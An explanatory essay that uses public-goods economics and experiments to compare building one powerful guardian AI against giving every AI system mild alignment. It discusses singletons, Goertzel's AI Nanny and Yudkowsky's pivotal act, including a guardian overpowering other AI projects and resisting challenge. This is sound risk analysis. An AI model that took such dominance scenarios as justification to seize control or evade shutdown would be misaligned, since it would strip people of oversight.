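# One robustly caring guardian AI or mild alignment in every AI system

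## The question and the two rules behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human interests. Most of this work deals with one system at a time. A developer trains a model, tests it and tries to find out whether it will behave. But several companies and states are building powerful AI systems in parallel, and people's welfare may come to depend on the combined behaviour of all those systems, including how they act towards one another. If so, it matters how alignment work is divided among the systems, as well as how much of it is done.

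Suppose that ten powerful AI systems exist and that the researchers, computing time and months of testing available for aligning them are fixed. This effort could go into making the leading system so reliable that it looks after people and holds off the other nine if they turn hostile. Or it could go into making all ten slightly safer. Few authors have given this choice its own name, but economists have studied a question with the same structure since the 1980s: when many parties contribute to something that everyone shares, does the result depend on the best contribution, the worst one, or the total?

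### Guardians, mild alignment, care and restraint

A guardian AI is one AI system strong enough to protect people from all other AI systems and robustly motivated to do so. It needs both properties because a strong system without that motive is itself a danger to people, and good motives do little to protect them once a stronger system attacks.

Robust alignment is alignment that persists through new situations, greater capability, pressure and attempts to change it. A model lacks it if it refuses to help a poisoner in a laboratory test but then helps after an hour of flattery.

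A mildly aligned AI system mostly pursues other goals, but it either gives human welfare a small but real weight or reliably avoids harming people. For example, a system that runs mines and factories for its own purposes might give people one per cent of its output. This is care, the willingness to spend resources on people. Or it might keep its diggers off inhabited land, which is restraint, meaning that it refrains from harming them. A system can have either without the other, so one that gives people part of its output may still poison their river, and one that avoids harming them may give them nothing.

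Mildness concerns how much weight human welfare carries among a system's goals, and robustness concerns whether that weight lasts. A tiny weight that no pressure can remove would be both mild and robust. The guardian proposal requires one AI whose care for humans is very strong and very durable, while the alternative requires a little lasting care or restraint in every AI.

### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

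A public good is something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Safety from hostile AI systems looks similar. If nobody releases an AI-designed pathogen, everyone is safe from it, including those who paid nothing towards the precautions.

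For a long time economists assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Greenhouse gases fit that assumption well. A Richmond Fed article on asteroid defence uses them as its example of a "summation" good, because a country can cut its emissions and still not solve the problem if the others keep polluting. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways, and described two extreme cases.

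One of them is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant owns a stretch of coast and decides how high a dyke to build there. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so a high dyke next to a low one is wasted. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on experimental economics, retells the story with four owners: if Carl builds low, Andy floods however high Andy has built. This is a weakest-link good, where the smallest single contribution sets the level for everybody. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, wrote the rule as

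X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is what individual i contributes and X is the amount that everyone gets.

Hirshleifer's other case is a city with several missile batteries around it and a single nuclear missile on its way. If any one battery hits the missile, the city survives, and the misses of the other crews cost nothing. Only the best shot counts. Hence the name best-shot good, for which the largest single contribution sets the level:

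X = max xᵢ

*Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) applies this formula to groups that compete for a prize, and gives examples from outside warfare. In fourball golf, the lower of two partners' scores counts as the team's score. In a joint research venture, one member's good invention makes the other members' weaker ones obsolete.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and Hirshleifer's correction contains a way to express that. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, give each a weight, and add them up:

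X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_I x_I

If every weight is one, this is the ordinary sum. Giving the smallest contribution a weight of one and the rest zero produces the weakest-link rule, and doing the same for the largest contribution produces the best-shot rule.

Sandler (2006) examined alliance burden sharing, counter-terrorism and efforts to curb the spread of weapons, and showed that different rules lead to very different policy conclusions. The rule also changes incentives, because people tend to match one another's efforts under a weakest-link rule and to leave the job to somebody else under a best-shot rule.

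Blomquist and colleagues have already applied the three rules to AI safety, with states and developers as the contributors. They apply the weakest-link rule to unsafe development because, like a disease outbreak, it could start in any one country and endanger all the others. They infer that every jurisdiction needs basic monitoring. Research falls under the best-shot rule in their view, since a single breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) could benefit everyone.

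That last example also weakens the idea of a fixed budget. If a technique developed for the leading system can be easily copied into the other nine, there is no need to choose between them. But testing each system, monitoring it in use, and persuading a reluctant developer to adopt the technique are harder to copy, so the choice remains for that work.

### Three tasks with different rules

Moving from states and developers to the AI systems themselves is difficult because human welfare is not one good, and no single rule covers it. It helps to separate three things that people would need from a population of powerful AI systems. This division is an inference from Hirshleifer's rules and is not in his papers.

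People need someone to provide them with food, medicine, income and advice. The best-shot rule is a fair first approximation for this need. If one system controls enough resources and is willing to share them, people can live well beside nine indifferent systems. This depends heavily on how much the provider controls and on the assumption that the other nine leave it and its beneficiaries alone.

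Provision can also work in a way that neither rule describes. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user, Alice, who must choose an action without knowing the facts that determine which action is best. She can consult several AI models, whose aims all differ from hers. If the models' aims taken together come close to Alice's, even though no single model's do (roughly the condition the paper calls approximate market alignment), competition among the models can give her the full benefit of one perfectly aligned adviser. The result is good even though the maximum of the individual alignments would be mediocre. However, the models only advise Alice, who makes the final decision herself, so the result does not carry over to systems that can act against her directly.

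People also need AI systems not to attack them, which requires every system to comply. If one system releases a pathogen, the restraint of nine others doesn't prevent the harm. This need follows the same rule as Anarchia's dyke, and it is the main reason to want at least mild restraint in every system.

The weakest-link rule holds strictly only for harms that reach everybody, though. *Flooding and the weak link game* has a variant in which the owners live along a stream and each must clear the debris from a stretch of it. A blockage then floods only the land upstream. Many harms from AI systems could be local in this way, such as a fraud against one bank or a breach of one company's network. For such harms, the number of misbehaving systems matters more than how bad the worst one is.

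The remaining task is to stop the attackers that do appear. One strong defender may be enough, as one accurate battery is enough to protect Hirshleifer's city from a single missile. But if a hundred missiles are coming, the defence has to stop all of them, because one hit destroys the city. A guardian AI would be in that position, since nine rivals could each attack many times and by many routes. The outcome would depend on how well the best defender handles the attack it is worst at stopping.

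Whether any defender can do this depends partly on cost. *Economics of Strategic Defense and the Global Public Good*, a paper on missile defence, sets four tests for a defensive system. It must be technically feasible, preserve the stability of mutual deterrence, be expensive for an adversary to overwhelm, and be politically feasible. According to the paper, past proposals failed all four, but a defence shared by the whole world might now pass.

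The test about low-resource attacks applies most directly to AI. A situation is offence-dominant when attacking takes fewer resources than defending. There, a guardian that is merely the strongest of ten systems would lose, and it would need several times its rivals' resources to hold them off. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the kinds of attack that advanced AI systems might attempt, and the answer may well differ between computer networks and pathogens.

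### How a working guardian changes the rule

If a guardian can reliably stop attackers, people no longer need every other system to refrain from attacking. The guardian makes the failures of other systems survivable, which turns a weakest-link problem into something closer to a best-shot one.

The economist Brooks makes a version of this point about the island itself in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Brooks argues that an anxious owner on Anarchia is free to build a dyke around all of his land, including the inland boundary, and would then stay dry even if his neighbour built nothing.

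Brooks calculates the cost of dykes on a square island that two owners split down the middle. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the inland boundary adds one more. Enclosing his own half therefore costs the anxious owner three units for each extra bit of height, compared with two for the coast alone. If his neighbour also builds along the other coast, the total is five units, compared with four for a common dyke around the island. Self-protection is well worth this extra cost when the owners can't rely on each other, but is otherwise wasteful.

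A guardian AI resembles that inland dyke. It would take more resources than universal good behaviour, but it works even when some AI systems behave badly. The comparison is not Brooks's, and it fails in one respect, because a guardian protects people by acting on other AI systems, while a dyke gives its owner no power over the neighbour.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the guardian works. Suppose each of the ten systems starts with a 90% chance of never attacking people, and the available effort can raise either the leading system's chance to 99.9% or every system's chance to 95%.

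| | Effort on the leading system | Effort spread over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable system (maximum) | 99.9% | 95% |
| Least reliable system (minimum) | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that none of the ten attacks | 39% | 60% |

The bottom row assumes that the systems fail independently, so the chances multiply: 0.999 × 0.9⁹ in one case and 0.95¹⁰ in the other. Ten fairly safe systems can make a rather unsafe world, which the minimum alone does not show. Systems that share training methods would tend to fail together, which would bring the bottom row closer to the minimum.

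Now let d be the chance that the leading system, if it is itself reliable, can stop whatever the other nine attempt. Write r for the reliability of the leading system and s for that of each of the others. Assume as well that nobody can stop the leading system if it turns on people. The chance that people stay safe is then

r × [d + (1 − d) × s⁹]

When d is zero, there is effectively no guardian, and spreading the effort gives people a 60% chance of staying safe, compared with 39% for concentrating it. When d is one half, spreading is still better, by about 77% to 69%. Concentrating the effort is better only when d exceeds roughly 81%. That threshold is not reliable, because it depends on the starting numbers. The formula's structure is more informative than the threshold. As d approaches one, the reliability of the other nine systems stops mattering and people's chance of staying safe approaches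 r, so nobody survives if the guardian fails.

A guardian has this effect only if it works, so a plan for one is not enough. A small piece of evidence on this difference comes from the Cold War. In *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function*, Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2014) tested whether the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-shield programme of the 1980s, had moved NATO from a summation rule towards a best-shot one. They found no such break in their data for 1970 to 1990, and they conclude that the programme left the core of deterrence unchanged and was a public good for the United States but not for the alliance. The United States never deployed the shield, so the result cannot show what a working one would have done. But it suggests that allies of a would-be protector should not assume the rule has changed because somebody has announced a programme.

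Even a guardian that works poses a risk, because anything that can stop every other AI system can also dominate people, and so can whoever commands it. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an essay about who would end up controlling such a system, describes the best case as some sort of benevolent dictatorship, in which one party makes sure no one else can challenge its power.

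## Economic models of the strongest and the weakest contributor

The example of ten AI systems treated each system's reliability as fixed, but making a system reliable takes time and money. Each developer decides how many months to test a system before release, and part of the benefit of that testing goes to everyone else. Each developer therefore has some reason to test less than would be best for all of them together, which economists call free riding. The damage from free riding depends on the rule by which separate efforts combine into a common result.

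The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, built a model of this for programmers and system administrators whose combined work keeps a computer system running. Agent i puts in an effort xᵢ, and each unit of effort costs that agent cᵢ. The agent gains vᵢ if the system works. F stands for the combined effort, which is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the individual efforts, and P(F) is the chance that the system works. More effort always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The agent's expected payoff is

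P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Varian does not discuss AI, but the model can be applied to it by treating developers as the agents, their work to make their AI systems safe as the effort, and a world in which no AI causes a catastrophe as the working system.

### Why one contributor settles the result

Suppose that only agent i's own effort counts. The agent raises its effort to the level x̄ᵢ, where the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. At that level, vᵢP′(x̄ᵢ) = cᵢ, where P′ is the gain in reliability from one more unit of effort. The level depends only on the agent's benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ. An agent who cares a lot about the outcome, or who can improve it at low cost, has a high ratio and therefore a high x̄ᵢ.

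With two agents, each one's best effort depends on what the other does. Economists write this as a reaction function. Under the weakest-link rule, agent 1's reaction function is

f₁(x₂) = min(x₂, x̄₁)

Agent 1 matches agent 2's effort up to x̄₁ and then stops. Effort beyond agent 2's would be wasted, and effort beyond x̄₁ would cost more than it is worth. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Here, any effort level from zero up to the smaller of x̄₁ and x̄₂ is an equilibrium if both agents choose it. The highest of these equilibria is best for everybody, so Varian treats it as the likely outcome. In that equilibrium, the agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines the reliability of the whole system.

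When efforts add up, agent 1's reaction function is x̄₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative. Each unit of effort from agent 2 replaces one that agent 1 would otherwise supply, and in equilibrium the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort. Varian reaches the same conclusion for the best-shot rule, where any effort below the highest is wasted. That agent doesn't always have the lowest cost, because a high ratio can also come from having a lot at stake.

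### Three developers

The difference is easier to see with a specific formula, P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which is zero without effort and approaches one as effort grows. An agent acting alone chooses effort x̄ = ln(v/c), which gives a reliability of 1 − c/v. The example uses three developers with invented benefit-cost ratios (v/c) of 20, 5 and 1.25.

| | Best-shot | Weakest-link (best equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|
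| Ratios of 20, 5 and 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Highest ratio raised to 100 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Lowest ratio raised to 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Making the most careful developer five times as careful does nothing for a weakest-link good, and bringing the careless one up to the middle does nothing for a best-shot good. The gains also differ greatly in size, because the most careful developer was already at 0.95 and had little room to improve, while the careless one's improvement adds 60 percentage points. But once two developers are tied at 5, raising only one of them does nothing more for the weakest-link good, and in a field of a hundred similar developers, all hundred would have to improve together.

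The formula also applies to mild alignment if the agents are the AI systems themselves and v is the weight that a system gives to human safety. A system whose ratio is below one makes no effort, and under the weakest-link rule one such system reduces reliability to zero. To reach 0.99, every system would need a ratio of 100. The ratio compares v with what a system gives up by refraining from harm, so a system that cares very little about people can still reach 100 if what it gives up matters to it a hundred times less than their safety. On this model, mild alignment is enough only where systems give up very little by refraining from harm.

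Selfish choices fall much further short of the social optimum in the weakest-link case. Suppose a unit of effort costs each developer 1, so the three values are 20, 5 and 1.25, which add up to 26.25. Under Varian's formulas, the socially optimal reliability of the best-shot good is 0.96, and the leader already supplies 0.95 out of self-interest. The optimal reliability of the weakest-link good is 0.89, but selfish choices produce 0.20 at most.

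The leader could close much of this gap by paying the laggard. If all three developers moved from 0.20 to 0.80, each would spend about 1.39 more on effort. The laggard would gain only 0.75 from the extra safety, so it would lose 0.64 and refuse. The leader would be about 10.6 better off, so it could cover the laggard's loss many times over, provided it could check that the laggard had done the work.

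Courts offer another way to close it. Varian shows that making developers pay for every failure is not enough under the weakest-link rule, and that a negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of due care, and a party that falls below it pays for the other's losses if the system fails. A party below the standard therefore bears the whole loss from a failure but only its own costs of effort, so it gains by doing more. Effort beyond the standard is wasted because the other party has stopped there. When efforts add up, Varian would instead fine the agent who can reduce the risk most cheaply. For AI, this would mean a minimum standard for every developer where the weakest link matters, and liability for the best-placed developer where efforts add up.

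### Who becomes the provider

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that a best-shot game can have several equilibria, each with a different agent doing all the work, because an agent will leave the job to someone less keen if that person's effort is good enough. This qualifies Varian's claim that the highest ratio determines the outcome in the best-shot case.

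The three developers come very close to this. Measured in units of effort, the leader gets 16.004 from supplying a reliability of 0.95 itself and 16.000 from relying on the middle developer's 0.80. If the middle developer's ratio were 6 instead of 5, the leader would get 16.67 by doing nothing. There would then be two equilibria, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.83, and a leader that could announce its inaction first would choose the less reliable one. This is an instance of Varian's general result that letting agents move one after another never raises reliability, and sometimes lowers it, when efforts add up or only the best effort counts.

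In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's welfare is their private spending multiplied by the amount of the public good. Either may end up as the provider, who spends 4 on the good and has a welfare of 16, while the other spends nothing on it and has a welfare of 32. If the provider instead gives half of their income to the other person, the recipient has 12 and spends 6 of it on the good. Both are then better off, with the giver's welfare at 24 and the recipient's at 36.

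The same logic would apply if several states or companies agreed to fund one protective AI project. They would pool their resources in the best-placed provider instead of each waiting for another to act. In the example, though, the recipient can only use the money to provide the good or spend it on other things, while a guardian AI project could also use what it receives against the donors.

### What happens as the number of systems grows

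Varian finds that systems become less reliable as agents join under the weakest-link rule, and more reliable when efforts add up. If agents differ in their costs, adding more of them will probably raise the highest cost in the group and lower the lowest. Suppose that each developer's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the full value of a working system. With the same formula for P, average reliability in the weakest-link case is 1/(n + 1) for n developers, even if they always reach the best equilibrium. That is 0.33 for two developers and 0.09 for ten. Under the best-shot rule, if the developer with the lowest cost provides the effort, average reliability is n/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two developers and 0.91 for ten.

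This result depends on the agents being different. If they are all identical, Varian's model gives the same weakest-link reliability for two as for two thousand. Adding a developer just like the existing ones therefore does no harm. More developers are a danger because they make it more likely that one of them is unusually careless.

But even identical agents may do worse in large groups. Cornes and Hartley studied rules under which the lowest contribution matters most but the others still matter a little. Each such rule has only one equilibrium, so there is no need to guess which one people will choose. As they moved the rule towards the strict minimum, this equilibrium did not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium. Contributions were also lower in larger groups. In a simple version of their example, identical people would each put half of their income into the good in the best equilibrium.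 In the limiting equilibrium, each puts in a third when there are two people and an eleventh when there are ten.

### Attackers and defenders

In a short final section, Varian adds an attacker who wants the system to fail. The defender makes an effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system works, while the attacker makes an effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if it fails. Reliability depends on the difference x − y. Varian concludes that the outcome depends on which is lower, the defender's ratio of cost to benefit (c/v) or the attacker's (d/w). If the defender's is lower, the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker away, and the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

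This would favour a guardian AI that can defend with little effort and has much at stake, because its rivals wouldn't attack. But the algebra here is weaker than in the rest of the paper. Varian assumes that each extra unit of net defence helps less than the last. For an attacker, this means that each extra unit of attack does more damage than the last, so a large attack can be worthwhile even when a small one isn't.

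A defender with v/c = 20 chooses an effort of about 3 and reaches a reliability of 0.95. An attacker that gains 10 from a failure and pays 1 per unit of effort has a worse ratio than the defender, so by Varian's rule it gives up. Its expected gain is then 0.5, from the 5% chance that the system fails anyway. But if it spends 3, it cancels out the whole defence and gains 10 at a cost of 3. Doing nothing is better only for an attacker that cannot afford more than about 1.26 units, roughly two-fifths of the defender's effort. The other case is also flawed, because at the point Varian gives, the defender could save money by doing slightly less.

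A guardian's cost advantage therefore deters small attacks but may not deter a rival with enough resources for one overwhelming attack. The guardian would also have to keep its rivals' resources well below its own, which is much more intrusive than defence.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer tested all three rules on people playing for money. In the best-shot game, one player chose a contribution, the other saw it and then chose too, and the larger of the two contributions set a benefit that both received. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on laboratory tests of economic theory, lists the payoffs:

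| Largest contribution | Benefit to each player | Left over for a player who pays for it alone |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

The second player does best by paying $3.28 if the first gives nothing, and by paying nothing if the first gives anything. A selfish first player who anticipates this contributes nothing and receives $3.70, leaving the second player with $0.42. According to the book, this is roughly what happened.

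Harrison and Hirshleifer report that behaviour strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules when players moved in turn. When both players chose simultaneously, without seeing the other's decision, their behaviour moved only part of the way towards the predicted result. This matters for AI developers, who often decide on safety work without knowing what their competitors are doing.

It also matters whether players know each other's payoffs. In 1992 Prasnikar and Roth repeated the best-shot game, but kept each person in the same role for all ten matches. When players knew that their opponents had the same payoffs as they did, no first mover contributed anything in the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, most matches still ended with one person paying $3.28 and the other nothing, but the first mover paid in over half of these. In both cases one player usually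 provided the public good, and theory failed only to predict which one.

People also resent being exploited. Gächter (2009) compared contributing in turn with contributing simultaneously in another two-person public-good game. In one version, contributing in turn lowered the total, as theory predicts. But first movers gained less from their position than they should have in theory, because second movers were willing to punish those who gave nothing.

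#### Large groups and the weakest link

The early weakest-link results were encouraging partly because the groups were small. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) review the later evidence in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*. Theory predicted behavior well with two players and fairly well with three, but in larger groups contributions typically fell quickly to the lowest level allowed. For the same reason, Cornes and Hartley reject the idea that people will naturally find the equilibrium that is best for everyone.

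In the usual version of the game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. A player who picks k when the lowest number in the group is m receives

0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k

Each player gets 1.3 if everyone picks 7 and 0.7 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while another picks 1 gets 0.1.

With these payoffs, picking 7 becomes much riskier as the group grows. Suppose that each of the other players will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them pick 7. A single partner must be at least 50% likely to do so. With three partners, each must be at least 79% likely, with nine 93%, and with ninety-nine 99.3%. A player who is public-spirited and thinks well of everyone else can therefore still be right to pick 1.

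Cartwright and colleagues tried to fix this by letting one member of a four-player group choose first and in public. Some groups did well by following a leader who picked a high number, but most still did poorly. It made no difference whether the leaders had volunteered or the experimenters had picked them at random. The researchers mostly blamed the leaders, whose choices were often too low to be worth following. A leading AI company that sets a good example may therefore help, but it can't count on the rest of the industry to follow.

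Rules with consequences seem to work better. Fatas (2015) found that contributions rise when a group can exclude its lowest contributor. Groups moved almost at once to full contributions where the average or the maximum effort counted. In *Dissecting the Role of Unilateral and Tie Punishment*, Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2017) gave a central authority the power to punish whoever contributed least, and calculated how severe the punishment had to be for everyone to contribute fully. Their results broadly matched the calculation. However, an authority that can watch every AI system and punish the worst already has some of a guardian's power, so a weakest-link policy may need a strong party to enforce it.

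#### One strong member or three middling ones

The laboratory study closest to the choice between a guardian and mild alignment is Sheremeta's (2011) *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, in which groups competed for a prize. Each group had one strongly motivated player, to whom winning was worth 60, and two weakly motivated players, to whom it was worth 30 each. Theory predicts that the strong player spends 15 and the weak players nothing under the best-shot rule, and that everyone spends 7.5 under the weakest-link rule. Roughly as predicted, the strong players did most of the spending in the best-shot contests, and all three players spent about the same amount in the weakest-link contests.

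Sheremeta then kept the total motivation the same but shifted more of it to one person. A group with values of 90, 15 and 15 competed against a group with values of 60, 30 and 30. The group with more concentrated motivation was more likely to win when only the best effort counted, and the other group was more likely to win when the worst effort counted.

In the third contest, where efforts added up, theory predicted that the group with the keen member would win 60% of the time, but the more even group was more likely to win. Players of both types spent more than predicted, and the weak players did not leave the work to the strong one as expected. If this holds outside the laboratory, spreading motivation around is better than it would be if players were purely selfish, even for some goods that don't depend on the weakest contributor. But the players were people with small sums at stake, and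 the experiment doesn't show that AI systems or their developers would have the same team spirit.

### A guardian's strength and its danger in one calculation

Models and experiments of this sort apply one rule at a time, but a world with a guardian AI involves both the restraint of many systems and the strength of one defender. The illustrative calculation below combines the two. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of the works above. It has the same structure as the formula for ten systems, but it allows for more systems and is used to calculate how dangerous a guardian can be before people are better off without it.

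Let n be the number of AI systems other than the guardian, and p the chance that any one of them refrains from catastrophic harm over the whole period in question. Without a guardian, people are safe only if all n refrain, which has a probability of pⁿ. Let g be the chance that the guardian stops a violation if there is one. The chance of safety is then

pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)g

But the guardian may harm people itself, or somebody may use it against them. Let m be the chance of either, and assume that nobody could stop it. The chance of safety with a guardian is then

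[pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)g] × (1 − m)

Like the example of ten systems, the calculation assumes that failures are independent, so pⁿ is too pessimistic if the systems share training methods. It also assumes that one unstopped violation is fatal.

With 100 systems that are each 99% reliable, people have a 37% chance of safety without a guardian. A guardian that works half the time changes this to 68% × (1 − m), so it is worth having if m is below about 46%. This limit compares the guardian with doing nothing, but the same money and talent might have made the other systems safer. If they could have halved every system's chance of failing to 0.5%, the chance of safety without a guardian would have been 61%, and the guardian would be the better choice only if m were below about 11%.

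| Number of systems | Reliability of each | Safe without a guardian | Safe with a guardian (g = 0.5, m = 0) | Highest acceptable m, compared with doing nothing | Highest acceptable m, compared with halving every failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 68% | 46% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 90% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.004% | 50% | almost 100% | 99% |

In the middle row, the other systems are already so reliable that a guardian adds little, and even a small chance that it will turn on people outweighs the benefit. This is the strongest case for mild but dependable restraint in every system.

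The bottom row is less intuitive. A thousand systems that are each 99% reliable will almost certainly produce at least one violation, and halving their failure rate raises the chance of safety only from 0.004% to 0.7%, so small improvements in p barely help. Even in a weakest-link problem, only a strong defender helps much when the weak links are too many and too weak. The high limits on m in that row don't justify choosing a dangerous guardian, since a guardian with m at 90% would give people a 5% chance of safety.

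This conclusion depends heavily on what g means. The formula gives the guardian a single draw: either it can handle all the violations or it can't. That might be right if its success depended on one decisive advantage, such as control over the computing hardware that every other system needs. If it must stop each attack separately, with the same independent chance of success each time, the chance of safety (leaving m aside) becomes

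[1 − (1 − p)(1 − g)]ⁿ

If the guardian has a 50% chance of stopping each attack independently, people have a 61% chance of staying safe with 100 systems that are each 99% reliable. They would have a 68% chance if the guardian were equally likely to stop all attacks or none. With 1,000 such systems, the chances are 0.7% and 50%. A guardian that stops half of the attacks is therefore no better than halving each system's failure rate. With 1,000 systems, it would have to stop about 93% of attacks to give people an even chance of staying safe, and about 99% to give them a 90% chance.

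The guardian's arrival could also change p. In Varian's best-shot case, the other agents stop contributing once someone else provides the good, and developers who feel safe behind a guardian might similarly cut back on testing. If this lowered the reliability of the 100 systems from 99% to 98%, the highest acceptable m, compared with doing nothing, would drop from 46% to 35%. But a guardian might deter hostile systems from attacking. If deterrence instead raised reliability to 99.5%, the limit would rise to 54%. Both effects could occur together.

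## Proposals for one protective AI: the AI Nanny and the pivotal act

How well a guardian AI protects people and how likely it is to harm them depend on the job its makers give it, how long it stays in charge and whether anyone can switch it off. The best-known proposals are only sketches, and they differ on all three points.

### Stopping dangerous AI or steering the world

The broadest of these ideas is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower.

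A singleton need not interfere much in people's lives. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that the world's inhabitants hardly notice, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security. A minimal guardian would be like this, stopping dangerous AI systems and otherwise leaving people alone. A steering guardian would also decide how the world should develop, for example by sharing out wealth. Bostrom wants a singleton to do both kinds of work. A minimal guardian could prevent an arms race, but it would take a steering guardian to change which traits help people or machines survive and multiply, so that evolution doesn't have terrible results.

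A singleton could also consist of many agents rather than one machine. Bostrom suggests that it could arise from a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining. If the agents were AI systems, an extension of Bostrom's example, mild restraint in most of them could add up to a collective guardian. This would work only if the well-behaved systems controlled enough resources to make exclusion a serious disadvantage.

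The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a steering guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His AI Nanny is a machine that would keep technology under control while people work out how to reach the Singularity safely. The Singularity is the point at which machines far more intelligent than humans begin to transform the world. The table lists the properties that Goertzel gives the AI Nanny. The right-hand column, which is not Goertzel's, covers whether a minimal guardian would need them too.

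| Property of the AI Nanny | Would a minimal guardian need it? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence as far above that of humans as humans are above apes | Probably something close, to outwit other advanced AI systems |
| Links to surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical | Yes |
| Control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars | Enough to shut down a project that resists |
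| A design that chooses whatever actions best serve an explicit set of goals | Not necessarily, but its makers must know what it is aiming at |
| Strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence | Yes |
| A mandate to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to pursue its goals | Only for dangerous AI |
| A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | No |
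| A strong inhibition against actions with results that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance | Helpful, but a majority might oppose a necessary shutdown |
| Openness to thoughtful people who think it is misreading its goals | Yes |
| A mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | It needs some way to end, but not this one |

The Nanny's mandate to prevent threatening technologies extends beyond AI. Because its goals include ending disease and scarcity, it might suppress a non-AI invention that interferes with that work. A minimal guardian has fewer goals to protect and therefore fewer reasons to interfere.

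Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, reduces the guardian's job to one task. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, must use it for a pivotal act. This is a single, very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He uses it as a slightly exaggerated measure of how powerful the AI would have to be, and does not advocate doing it.

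According to *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, by late 2021 researchers were also using the term more broadly, for any good event that secures a win or makes one much more likely. Such an event need not involve attacking anybody. For example, if an AI could copy fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, each would have 10,000 years to work on alignment for every year that passed outside. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that people have stretched the term further, to cover measures that merely delay AGI by a few years or decades.

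Yudkowsky also distinguishes two ways to align a very powerful AI, which roughly match the steering and minimal guardians. One is to build a "Sovereign" that wants what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, so that they could safely let it run the future without being able to stop it. The other is a corrigible AI, which does not share all human values but accepts correction and shutdown. He considers both unworkable with 2022 methods. A Sovereign would have to learn something too complicated to get right on the first try. A corrigible AI looks less hopeless to him, and would be enough for a pivotal act.

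### How long a guardian rules and who can stop it

Bostrom's singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind-control technology became good enough for it to suppress every challenge from within. This matters most if the singleton turns out badly. Today a badly run state may lose ground to its competitors, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Under a singleton, there would be no outside states to compete with it, take in its people, or serve as examples. Bostrom notes, however, that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it to reduce the danger.

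Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. The 200-year limit is arbitrary, and Goertzel suggests restarting the Nanny if people still don't know by then how to reach the Singularity safely. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also allows for a version that holds off the Singularity forever.

Two hundred years is a long time for a machine to go without a serious failure. Suppose a Nanny has a 1% chance each year of going irreversibly wrong (an invented figure). It would then have an 82% chance of lasting 20 years without such a failure, but only a 13% chance of lasting 200. This weakens Goertzel's reply to the question of what would happen if people solved the problem after only 20 years. He says they could wait out the other 180 in comfort, but they would also face the risk of failure in each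 of those years.

A pivotal act looks safer in this respect because the AI may need to act only briefly, but the effect has to last. If an AI burned all GPUs and then switched itself off, chip factories could make new ones. Either the AI would have to keep preventing this, which would make it something like a singleton, or people would have to use the delay to find a more permanent solution.

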